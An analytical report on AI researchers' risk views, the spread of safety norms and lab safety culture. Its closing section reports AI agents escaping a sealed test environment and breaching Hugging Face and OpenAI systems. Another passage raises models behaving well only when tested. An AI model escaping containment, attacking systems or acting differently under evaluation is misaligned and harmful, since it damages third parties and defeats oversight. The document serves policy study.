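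Experts think lesser disasters are much more likely than extinction, and newspapers sometimes confuse the two forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts surveyed by the MIT AI Risk Initiative put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10 per cent if nobody adds safeguards. Catastrophic harm meant anything that killed over a million people or cost over $100 billion, so one very expensive cyberattack would qualify.

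### The people who don't reply

About nine in ten of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2024 did not answer. Among those who did, 51 per cent gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10 per cent chance. If that share were half as large among those who did not answer, the figure for everyone invited would be 28 per cent (0.1 × 51 + 0.9 × 25.5). That would still be a large minority of the profession, rather than about half.

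It is hard to establish whether researchers who don't respond to surveys are less worried than those who do. In a reply to Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), which presented the 2023 results, one reader suspected that unconcerned researchers had not opened the survey. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the series, gives several reasons to doubt this. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95 per cent of those who answered one question reached the end. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median risk of 5 per cent, the same as everyone else.

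That last check is good evidence that researchers strongly worried about AI did not produce the result, but those who consider all talk of AI's future a waste of time may still have deleted the email. An informal poll, which Grace calls tiny, suggested that about a tenth of non-respondents decline because of their opinions.

O'Donovan and colleagues have a larger sample but a lower response rate. They report 7.6 per cent, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The 4,260 responses they analysed are only 4 per cent of the 99,516 people they invited. They in turn object that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. Both criticisms seem fair. The AI Impacts surveys are better at reaching a defined group of researchers, but the open question shows more of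 what researchers think about unprompted.

The AI Impacts sample also includes too few people from the frontier laboratories, which now publish less at the conferences used to build the sample. Some of their staff have publicly given high estimates of the risk. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, for instance, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

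All these large surveys predate the accidents of 2026, when AI agents attacked real companies. The only newer figures for ordinary researchers come from a small poll by Cybernews, a technology news site. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, says that in October 2026 nearly 40 per cent of 103 researchers wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems. That is a little above the 34 per cent who preferred a slower pace in 2024, but the questions differed. A sample of 103 would also have a margin of error of nine or ten percentage points even if Cybernews had chosen the researchers at random.

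### Small samples from China

Zhang and colleagues found that researchers' views differed somewhat by where they had taken their first degree. On a scale from 0 to 3, those who had studied in China rated the importance of reducing risks from US–China competition over AI at 2.26 on average, compared with 1.90 for those who had studied in the United States and 1.59 for those who had studied in Europe. But each respondent rated only 5 of 13 issues, so only about 200 people rated this one, and the difference between the Chinese and American groups was not statistically significant. People who had studied in China trusted both Chinese and Western technology companies more than people who had studied in the United States did, which does not suggest a profession divided into hostile groups.

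AI Impacts found in 2023 that researchers with first degrees from Asia expected human-level machines sooner than others did and gave higher median estimates of the chance of human extinction or disempowerment. They were 84 per cent as likely as the average researcher to respond, so a representative survey might show slightly more concern. This seems to conflict with Chan's claim that Chinese companies and policymakers mostly think runaway self-improvement is a long way off. But "Asia" includes India, Japan and South Korea, many of these researchers now live in America, and conference authors' guesses are poor evidence of what managers at Chinese companies believe.

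These surveys include far fewer researchers who work in China. Zhang and colleagues had so few that they excluded this group from their main comparison of trust in institutions. About 8 per cent of the people who told O'Donovan and colleagues where they worked named China, or roughly 300 people. That might be enough for a rough comparison, but the questionnaire was available only in English. The poll of 49 Chinese researchers that 80,000 Hours cites is from 2020. Nobody seems to have published a large recent survey, in Chinese as well as English, that asks researchers in both countries the same questions. Until someone does, claims about what Chinese researchers believe will depend on the published views of prominent scientists, who may not be typical.

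### What researchers know of the arguments

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) set out to test whether researchers dismiss catastrophic risk because they have never encountered the arguments for it. If so, outreach should be easy. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and received 111 responses. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were safety researchers.

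Only 21 per cent knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had never heard of it or had heard only the name. It refers to the idea that AI systems with quite different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. For "scalable oversight", which means ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, the figures were 23 and 58 per cent. The safety researchers, in turn, knew somewhat less than their colleagues about standard machine learning methods.

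Respondents who knew the terms were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 per cent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity rather than disagreement. But the sample was small, and only about 26 respondents knew the term. If they included all ten or so safety researchers, about two-fifths of the group had presumably chosen their jobs because they were already worried. Worry could also have led the others to learn the term, since people who are worried about AI read more about it.

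Knowing the jargon may matter less than Field supposes. Although most respondents were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, 51 per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. 77 per cent thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent considered those risks overstated, so at least a fifth of the sample must have held both views. These respondents are probably easier to interest in safety work than we would expect if we sorted researchers into optimists and pessimists.

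### Does contact change minds?

In early 2022, Vael Gates, then at Stanford University, interviewed about 100 AI researchers. Gates presented the standard arguments that AI poses an existential risk and asked each researcher to respond. Their objections were often practical. Field later used a language model to sort the objections in 42 of the transcripts. These included claims that human-level AI is too far away to worry about, that future systems will be tools without goals of their own, and that people can always switch them off.

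Gates and Maheen Shermohammed followed up with the researchers five or six months later. About half of those who replied said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and roughly 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new at work, which could mean anything from reading a few papers to changing research topic. These numbers are encouraging for a single conversation, but they are self-reported by researchers who had agreed to a long talk about the future of AI. Some may also have been polite because they were replying to the people who had run the interviews. There was no comparison group of similar researchers who hadn't been interviewed, and AI's rapid progress in the months after the interviews could have changed minds on its own.

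Field ran a small experiment with a comparison group. Each participant read one of four passages, chosen at random, and rated the same statements before and after. One passage was by Stuart Russell, one was Bill Joy's older warning about several technologies, and one was from Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future. The fourth was a magazine article about AI misuse that never mentioned extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the strong warnings did no better than the magazine article. Russell's passage came out as the most convincing. One participant dismissed a reading as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

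Only 87 people reached the final part, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could have missed anything but a large effect. Five minutes of reading is also much weaker exposure than months of work with a colleague who takes the risk seriously. The result suggests that a good essay is unlikely to win over the profession, but it is little evidence about the effects of seminars, joint projects or supervision.

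There is more evidence about how to present the risk than about what happens after it is presented. Field reports Gates's finding that machine learning researchers prefer material written by and for their peers, with more technical detail and less philosophy. This fits Hendrycks's plan to attract researchers with interesting problems. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents and recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead of extinction. But they wanted to mobilise the public, and a message that persuades voters might irritate an expert, who can see which parts are exaggerated.

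A convincing study would offer a workshop to researchers chosen at random from a list of volunteers, then compare what they and the remaining volunteers published over the next few years. Papers are public, so the study would not have to rely on self-reports. If 5 per cent of researchers took up safety work without the workshop and 10 per cent did so with it, the study would need about 430 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. No such study seems to exist, so neither supporters nor critics of broad engagement can say how often contact changes a researcher's work.

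### Whose definition of safety?

Some researchers want safer AI but dislike the field called AI safety. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) explain part of the reason in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, an ethnography of the community. They describe overlapping groups with roots in effective altruism, the study of existential risk, and longtermism (the view that protecting the far future should be a moral priority). They looked at the community's web forums and career advice, its forecasting, its research and its prize competitions, all of which recruit people as well as producing knowledge. A student might find the subject on a forum, get career advice from one community organisation, enter another's contest and then write papers that mostly community members read. Members who take jobs in companies, universities and government bring the community's assumptions with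 them.

A close-knit community can still be right, and its members worked on these problems when few others would. But the ethnography helps explain why outsiders resist. A robotics researcher who hears about instrumental convergence may feel asked to accept a whole moral outlook. The ethnography also gives outsiders a reason to ask who has checked the community's claims. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked at ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. Navaie coded the papers alone, and with a sample of ten the true share could be as high as 28 per cent, but even that would be low for work on preventing catastrophes.

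In *AI safety for everyone*, a systematic review of mostly peer-reviewed research, Balint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) object to tying the definition of AI safety closely to existential risk. They think this may exclude researchers who work on safety for other reasons, mislead the public into thinking that the field deals only with extinction, and lead people who doubt the predictions of extinction to resist safety measures in general. Their review found much practical work on current systems, including research on interpretability and on robustness to deliberate attack. They see this work as a continuation of older engineering safety. O’Donovan and colleagues similarly want researchers and policymakers to concentrate on harms that already concern the public.

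The survey results suggest that a broad definition would be more popular. A speaker who opens with misinformation or misuse, rather than extinction, is raising something most researchers already worry about. Extinction is the top concern of 3 per cent.

The danger is that safety research as a whole grows while work on catastrophic risk does not. Suppose a conference publishes 100 safety papers, 10 of them on loss of control, and a few years later publishes 300, still with only 10 on loss of control. Safety research has tripled, but the profession is no better prepared for the problem that led some people to found the field. A broad label also makes safetywashing easier, since almost any improvement in reliability can count as safety work.

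Navaie gives another reason to keep some of the work distinct. Most machine learning research measures average performance, so a system that succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time is excellent. Someone trying to prevent a catastrophe has to study the other 0.1 per cent and consider that a model might behave well only because it can tell it is being tested. Navaie doesn't reject the broad definition, and treats alignment as a core part of a wider safety effort. But the two parts need different standards of evidence, and a community that judges all safety papers by average scores will tend to reward easier work.

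It would be sensible to use the broad definition to invite people in and the narrow one to count their work. For example, a university could welcome anyone who wants to make AI systems safer, but report separately how much of its research concerns loss of control. Nobody appears to have tracked how many researchers who start by working on bias or misinformation later move on to catastrophic risks.

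## How safety norms have spread among machine learning researchers

A norm is something researchers expect of one another, not just an opinion about risk that a survey can record. It can spread when a conference rejects papers that ignore it, when staff take it to a new employer, or when a laboratory copies another it respects or gives in to a customer or a government. It can also be built into something everyone uses, such as a template or a standard test. Since 2019, three attempts have tested these routes: OpenAI's slow release of a language model, a passage NeurIPS required in papers, and the safety policies of frontier laboratories. It is easier to find out what people signed or wrote than what they did differently as a result.

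### GPT-2 and the habit of holding back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but declined to publish the full version. It feared that people would use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. OpenAI immediately released the smallest of the model's four sizes, with 124 million parameters, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own report, calls this a staged release. The company used the smaller models to study the risks of the larger ones, and gave four outside groups early access under legal agreements. One of the groups studied how terrorists might use the model.

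Some researchers thought OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 was a wise precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, said that staging achieved little because others could easily replicate the work, though it might set a useful precedent. Staging also delayed useful work. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* describes a doctor at Imperial College London who adapted GPT-2 to write scientific abstracts in only 24 hours, and who could have done so months earlier if OpenAI had released everything at once. Withholding a model also prevents independent researchers from evaluating it properly.

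Several organisations took similar precautions that year. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released GROVER, a model that writes and detects fake news, in stages. Hugging Face withheld some of its internal models, and Salesforce published a language model called CTRL with an analysis of its possible effects on society. Students at two universities replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, intended to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, at Brown University, published theirs, partly to show that it could be done.

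Conversation clearly changed what Leahy did, but withholding his model protected nobody once the Brown model was public. A norm of withholding works only if everyone who can build the model observes it. Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2019), who had all worked on the language model CTRL, concluded in *Pretrained AI Models* that the social norms among people who produce such models made self-regulation inadequate.

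There is also no good evidence that the delay prevented harm. OpenAI monitored public forums and found people discussing misuse, but found few plans to carry it out and no serious attempts. Solaiman and colleagues attribute the discussion to press coverage of the announcement. They could not rule out misuse by skilled groups such as state agencies, which are hard to observe. They were also assessing their own employer's decision.

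In the following years, most developers stopped withholding models on these grounds, and usually tested a model, added safeguards and then released it. Stability AI planned a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, but *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that someone leaked the parameters 12 days after the company first gave people access. OpenAI offered GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, through an API, an interface that lets customers use a model on the company's own computers. With an API, a developer can cut off abusers and also charge for every use, which probably helped the practice last. *Staged release*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that the term now means letting a few people use a model before everyone else, rather than releasing a weaker version first.

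The practice of documenting models also lasted. OpenAI published GPT-2 with a model card, a short standard document on what a model is for and where it fails. Researchers mostly at Google had proposed the format. Longer versions, often called system cards, were much easier for other developers to copy than the nine-month delay in GPT-2's full release, and they became the usual safety report for a new model.

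In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, saying the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system. It gave eleven partner organisations and more than 40 others access so they could repair their software. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, no major developer had judged a model too dangerous for the public since GPT-2. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had been OpenAI's policy director in 2019, so staff who changed employers may have brought the idea of withholding models with them.

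A week later, OpenAI restricted its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to a vetted group, as Tech Brew's *Calculated risks* (2026) reports. OpenAI seems to have imitated Anthropic, though it may instead have found the same danger in its own model. The developer Simon Willison pointed out that calling a model too dangerous to release is also good advertising, although he thought Anthropic's caution was justified. *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* relays press reports that OpenAI limited the release of a later model, GPT-5.6, at the request of the American government.

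In 2019, respect for OpenAI led a handful of laboratories and students to change their behaviour, but only for a few months. Seven years later, Anthropic could point to flaws in real software, which was probably a better reason for others to hold back than OpenAI's GPT-2 precedent.

### What NeurIPS authors wrote when they had to

Conferences can reach far more people than one laboratory's example. In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to discuss "the broader impact" of the work, including its possible good and bad effects on society. This discussion did not count towards the page limit, and researchers submitting theoretical papers could write that it did not apply to them. Technical reviewers could refer a paper to a team of ethics experts. Zhang and colleagues report that the conference rejected four papers on ethical grounds.

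Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. About 90 per cent of the papers had made some attempt. The average statement was 169 words long, or about seven sentences. The shortest said "Not applicable", and authors whose work was further from practical use tended to write less:

| Subject area | Papers that opted out | Average length |
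|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 words |
| Optimisation | 24% | 118 words |
| Applications | 2% | 203 words |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 words |

The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. At least six people co-wrote both that paper and the earlier report on GPT-2's release, so the most thorough response to the new rule came from researchers who were already used to writing about the social impact of their work.

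Opt-out rates under the rule were similar across continents, at 9 per cent for papers with North American authors, 11 per cent for Asia and 12 per cent for Europe. Statements from wholly American papers averaged 182 words, compared with 135 words across 97 wholly Chinese papers. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that different attitudes to ethics might explain this, but so might the difficulty of writing in English. Few other methods could have put the same question to researchers in both countries at once.

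The content of the statements was less impressive. Authors used words for positive effects more often than words for negative ones, though counting words is a crude test. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2021) studied a sample of 300 statements more closely. According to a summary by Ashurst and colleagues, 24 per cent discussed bias, 21 per cent robustness or reliability and 19 per cent privacy. Some authors claimed that their work had no negative effects, and others discussed its effects on their technical field instead of on society.

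A separate survey of authors found that the vast majority had spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half had spent less than one hour. Some valued the chance to think, and 16 per cent had asked someone outside the project for help. But an hour's writing at the end of a project can hardly change which experiments the authors ran. It might lead them to choose a different project next time, though nobody could detect that from the statements.

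The clearest change in conduct was the four rejections, which came from the ethics review. Ethics reviewers could contribute to a paper's rejection, but nobody had set a standard that the statements had to meet. Ashurst and colleagues attribute the weak statements to poor incentives and thin guidance. They also caution against judging the idea by its first year, when authors had few examples to follow.

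NeurIPS used the separate statement for only one year. The 2021 organisers consulted authors, who wanted more guidance and more freedom in how they discussed societal effects, and replaced the statement with a checklist. The checklist covers general good practice, such as whether others can reproduce the results, and includes a question about whether the authors discussed any potential negative effects on society. That discussion now counts towards the page limit. NeurIPS allowed an extra page, but authors can use it for other content.

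The checklist lets researchers discuss possible harms next to the method that might cause them, which is a more natural place. It also makes the rule's effect harder to measure, because the relevant sentences may be anywhere in a paper. The idea had already spread to EMNLP, a language processing conference, which introduced its own ethics statement. A conference mandate can therefore establish a written practice within a year in every country that sends papers, but there is little sign that this one changed what researchers chose to study.

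### From one company's safety policy to twelve

Frontier laboratories depend much less on conferences, since they can release a model without publishing a paper. Their main written norm is the frontier safety policy, a developer's published statement of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 as its Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required. Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not implement those safeguards.

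OpenAI published its own framework later that year, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic's policy with getting both to act. The timing makes imitation plausible, but the British government had also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so the companies may have been responding to that request, to each other or to both.

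Governments played a larger part in the next step. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) says that the Seoul commitments drew on the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Signatories promised to define the level at which risks become intolerable and, in extreme cases, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below that level. They were due to publish their policies by the Paris summit in February 2025, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025).

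METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, tracks who has complied. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with a published policy, up from three before Seoul. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories had not kept the promise, including all three Chinese ones. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* also lists Mistral in France, Inflection in the United States and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates among those with no framework. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

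Writing a policy became easier as more examples appeared. METR's *Published company policies* offers draft frameworks companies can adapt, including one for developers that have not reached the frontier. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers, has published technical reports on putting the policies into practice.

The Forum's members also did better on an earlier set of promises that 16 companies made to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed about its conduct. The six members averaged 74.4 per cent and the other ten 40.7 per cent, and every member scored higher than every non-member. Membership may have helped, through shared guidance or peer pressure. But the members are large companies under close public scrutiny, with more staff to write reports, so they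 might have scored better than the others even without the Forum. A company that does careful work but doesn't disclose it would also score badly.

### Releases without a safety report

Even companies with a policy have released models without the report that normally accompanies them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and said the model did not need one because it was not at the frontier. xAI released Grok 4 in July without a report and published one in August, after safety researchers at rival laboratories publicly criticised the company.

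All three companies had made the Seoul commitments. Their reasons differed, and OpenAI's can at least be defended, since a model weaker than those already on sale may add little risk. The public criticism of xAI shows that some researchers hold one another's employers to the norm, which the NeurIPS statements did not show. The criticism may have led xAI to publish, though xAI could have been planning to do so anyway. But a report that appears weeks after a release can't help anyone judge beforehand whether the release is safe.

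Laws have begun to replace peer pressure. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and issue a report when they release a new frontier model. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. The European Union goes further with rules for the most capable general-purpose models. In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS sees little doubt that these rules would cover a model like Mythos. Mowshowitz traces the American laws to the idea behind the policy Anthropic wrote in 2023. If that is right, the idea became a legal duty for Anthropic's competitors within about two years.

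### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

In February 2026 Anthropic removed the best-known part of that document. Firstpost reports that version 3.0 no longer requires the company to pause training or delay a release when its safeguards are inadequate for a model's abilities. Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now begins with recommendations for the whole industry. It requires regular risk reports, provides for outside review of them, and includes an appendix on commitments relating to competitors.

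Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments and will release a model whenever it finds its own arguments for release reasonable. He adds that the company had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. On that view, the old pledge to pause was never as firm as it looked, and a weaker promise that a company means to keep may be worth more than a strong one it would abandon under pressure. However, outsiders could have noticed if the company broke a pledge to pause, while a broken promise to weigh the arguments is much harder to prove.

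The revision is also hard to reconcile with the commitment Anthropic signed in Seoul not to develop or deploy an unacceptably risky model. That commitment did not depend on what competitors did. OpenAI had already loosened its policy in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Laboratories can copy exceptions like these as well as precautions, and if every developer may relax its rules when another does, one careless release could lead all of them to do so.

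By Mowshowitz's account, the policy led Anthropic itself to develop somewhat stronger safeguards, including those it had promised for models that might help people make dangerous weapons. That is better evidence than a count of signatures, but it comes from the company that wrote the policy and had the most invested in its success. It is much less clear whether the nine later adopters tested their models more carefully or mainly described what they were already doing. Finding out would require records of decisions that a company made differently because of its policy, such as postponing a release after a test.

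Laws do not fully solve the problem either. SB 53 requires each developer to follow a framework that the developer writes and can revise. Regulators can therefore hold Anthropic to its current policy but not to the pledge it withdrew. Anthropic's changelog lists four further versions of the policy between April and July 2026. Frequent revisions may mean the company is learning from experience, but they also make it harder for outsiders to track what it has promised.

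### What would make research norms bind?

In July 2026 Navaie proposed an explicit code of eight duties for research on AI safety and alignment. Among other things, researchers would have to report failed experiments, release enough material for others to check the work, and keep a register of what they don't know. For a major safety claim, they would also have to commission at least one replication by people trying to prove it wrong. The duties grow with the stakes. Someone exploring an early idea would only have to label guesses as guesses, disclose conflicts of interest and keep a simple register of uncertainties, while a claim a company uses to justify a release would have to meet the whole code.

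The code also addresses a problem from 2019, when OpenAI's staff found it hard to weigh the harms and benefits of publishing and asked for a better way to decide. Authors could publish everything, remove dangerous details, share those details only with vetted outsiders, or delay publication. A committee with at least one independent member would record who might misuse the material and how, and set a date or condition for reconsidering the decision. Its members would sign a public notice that something had been withheld, and anyone could challenge the decision.

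Navaie tried the scoring scheme on eight influential papers, including work from OpenAI and Anthropic, and gave each paper 0, 1 or 2 for every duty. All eight scored 0 for their treatment of uncertainty and for full reporting of results, interests and records. Navaie also says that independent verification scored near zero everywhere, but the published averages for three of the four subfields were between 0.75 and 1. One author did most of the scoring and chose the papers as illustrations, so the exercise shows that people can apply the scheme but gives little evidence about the field.

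A laboratory that adopted such a code alone would take on the burden of hostile checks while its competitors moved faster. Anthropic cited this difficulty in February. Navaie suggests three ways to address it. Conferences could make compliance a condition of acceptance. Funders could set aside 5 to 10 per cent of their safety research budgets for teams that try to refute important claims. Regulators could write the duties into codes of practice and government purchasing rules, so that compliance would help companies win customers.

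The NeurIPS experience suggests that the conference route would bring quick compliance, much of it superficial. Navaie expects this and proposes random audits, along with a lottery that sends some major claims to independent testers. How many audits a conference needs depends on what researchers stand to lose. Suppose doing the checks properly takes 200 hours, and a team caught faking them would lose reputation worth 1,000 hours of work. If audits always catch a fake, a team loses less on average by faking whenever the conference audits fewer than 20 per cent of papers. Few volunteer reviewers would have time to audit that many, so someone would have to pay for the audits.

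Conferences also have no control over results that frontier laboratories don't publish. Laws and purchasing rules could influence those companies, but purchasing rules are largely untested for this purpose. Customers played little visible part in the spread of staged release, impact statements or safety policies.

Navaie accepts that nobody yet knows whether following the code would make research more reliable, and proposes that a conference, funder or laboratory test this by applying the code to one group of projects and comparing the results with those of another group. NeurIPS could have run a similar trial in 2020. If it had required impact statements from a randomly chosen half of its authors, researchers could now compare what the two halves went on to study.

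## Safety culture inside competing laboratories

A laboratory that stops to investigate a warning loses time to its competitors. Some people believe a strong safety culture can lead it to stop anyway. Others expect money and rivalry to outweigh that culture, and would rely only on laws and outside inspectors.

Suppose a test of a new model shows a 5 per cent chance that carrying on will cause an accident that does $50 billion of damage, of which the company would bear $2 billion. A pause that removes the danger would cost $500 million. A manager who counts only the company's losses will carry on, because the expected loss is $100 million, while one who counts everybody's losses will pause, because the expected loss is $2.5 billion. Safety culture is an attempt to produce managers who count everybody's losses. A law that made the company pay for $12 billion of the damage would also give a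 manager who counts only the company's losses reason to pause, since the company's expected loss would then be $600 million.

Both remedies depend on someone noticing the result, estimating the danger honestly and telling the manager. A regulator who hears about it only after the accident can't do that. The most useful evidence about a laboratory is therefore what it did between a first warning and a decision, and how it treated staff who brought bad news.

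### Why AI companies find it difficult

AI researchers disagree about which risks matter, whereas everyone at an airline agrees that crashes must be prevented. Pilots also share the danger with their passengers, while the worst AI risks are rare or still in the future and would mostly hurt people outside the company. Airlines and nuclear plants keep their staff careful through routines such as checklists and emergency drills, but AI laboratories can't write checklists for dangers that nobody has seen yet.

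AI companies also inherited their habits from universities and start-ups, which seldom had to think about accidents. Universities taught researchers to publish openly and rarely asked them what harm a result might do. The habit of releasing a product quickly and fixing it later came from start-ups. These habits are hard to change once a company has grown. Managers who want to change them need staff who care about safety, but companies have mostly hired for other qualities.

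Some of these obstacles have shrunk. The accidents of 2026 gave laboratories near misses of their own to study and rehearse. The accidents also hurt the developers. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure as well as another company's systems. Searching for future dangers through red-teaming and outside audits can partly replace routine, but audits work best in companies that want to know the answer, and carmakers that did not want to know cheated on their emissions tests.

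The difficulty matters most for a plan many people in AI safety have discussed, in which developers use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe and stop if the next one looks dangerous. The plan depends on an unusually reliable organisation. Before each step, someone must ask whether the new system is safe even to run, and an indefinite pause must be a real option. Everyone with power over the project, including senior engineers, must see being ready to stop as part of their job.

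Most companies would struggle to pause work that looks dangerous. The signs of danger may be subtle, and people are slow to notice facts that would force them to abandon a major plan. A pause leaves hundreds of staff without clear work and worried about redundancy, so they press their managers to resume. Engineers who don't believe in the danger find ways around the precautions or take their knowledge to a competitor. The hospital programmes that changed staff habits took years of attention from senior managers. A company can give that much attention to only a few things at once, so safety will usually be neglected unless it is one of the top priorities.

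Supporters of regulation see all this as a reason not to wait for laboratories to develop a safety culture on their own. They point out that banks, airlines and medical researchers developed their elaborate precautions under regulation, and they expect careful habits to follow once regulators penalize carelessness. They are largely right, but rules can also damage a culture. Staff who think a rule exists only to protect their employer from blame learn to ignore it, and may then ignore the rules that matter.

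### OpenAI's lost safety staff

OpenAI has been the longest test of whether a laboratory can rely on its culture for safety. When it created a for-profit arm in 2019, Miles Brundage, who worked on policy there, was worried at first but was reassured, partly because so many colleagues had raised the same concern. He wrote that "ultimately this is a matter of culture". Obsolete's *End of an Era* includes the remark in its account of his departure five years later, when OpenAI also disbanded the team he led, which worked on preparing for AGI.

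The first big test came in November 2023, when OpenAI's non-profit board fired Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's 770 employees signed a letter calling for his return, and Brundage was one of the first to sign. Altman came back within days, and three board members who had focused on AGI safety lost their seats. The episode shows that a board with the legal power to restrain a company may be unable to use it if the staff refuse to go along. The letter is not evidence that the staff didn't care about safety, since many may have thought that the board had handled the matter badly or feared that the company would collapse.

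In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. He wrote that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). His co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, had left days earlier, and OpenAI dissolved the team. The company had promised the team 20 per cent of its computing resources, but Lawfare quotes Leike as saying that his researchers had been "struggling for compute". An outside auditor could have settled whether the team received its promised share, because computing power is easy to measure.

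Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* named eight people known for concern about AI safety who had recently left, two of whom OpenAI had reportedly fired for allegedly leaking information. In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also resigned, estimated that about 16 of some 30 staff working on AGI safety remained by August. He described the departures as people "individually giving up" rather than a coordinated protest. People who resign in frustration are not impartial. Some of the others may have left for ordinary reasons, but losing nearly half of a specialist group weakens a company's safety work whatever the reasons.

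Leike and another senior researcher, John Schulman, went to Anthropic. Their moves may have strengthened safety culture at one laboratory while weakening it at another. If every leading developer can cause a catastrophe, such moves may do little to reduce the total risk. They could even increase it if the company that loses its most cautious people is also the most reckless.

OpenAI wanted departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. Kokotajlo refused, putting nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk, and the company backed down after press coverage. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) describe his case in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, alongside a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, signed by thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The signatories complained that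 confidentiality agreements silenced them and that whistleblower laws did not help, because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal activity, and much of what the signatories feared was legal.

### Six weeks of warning

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, summarise the company's own report, published on 26 August. By 26 May, models in a test environment that was supposed to be sealed had reached the open internet, and an internal team had noticed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, adds that OpenAI let the evaluation continue. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), this was one of several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

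The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, more than six weeks after the team's discovery. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on 16 July. According to its technical report, OpenAI did not learn until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

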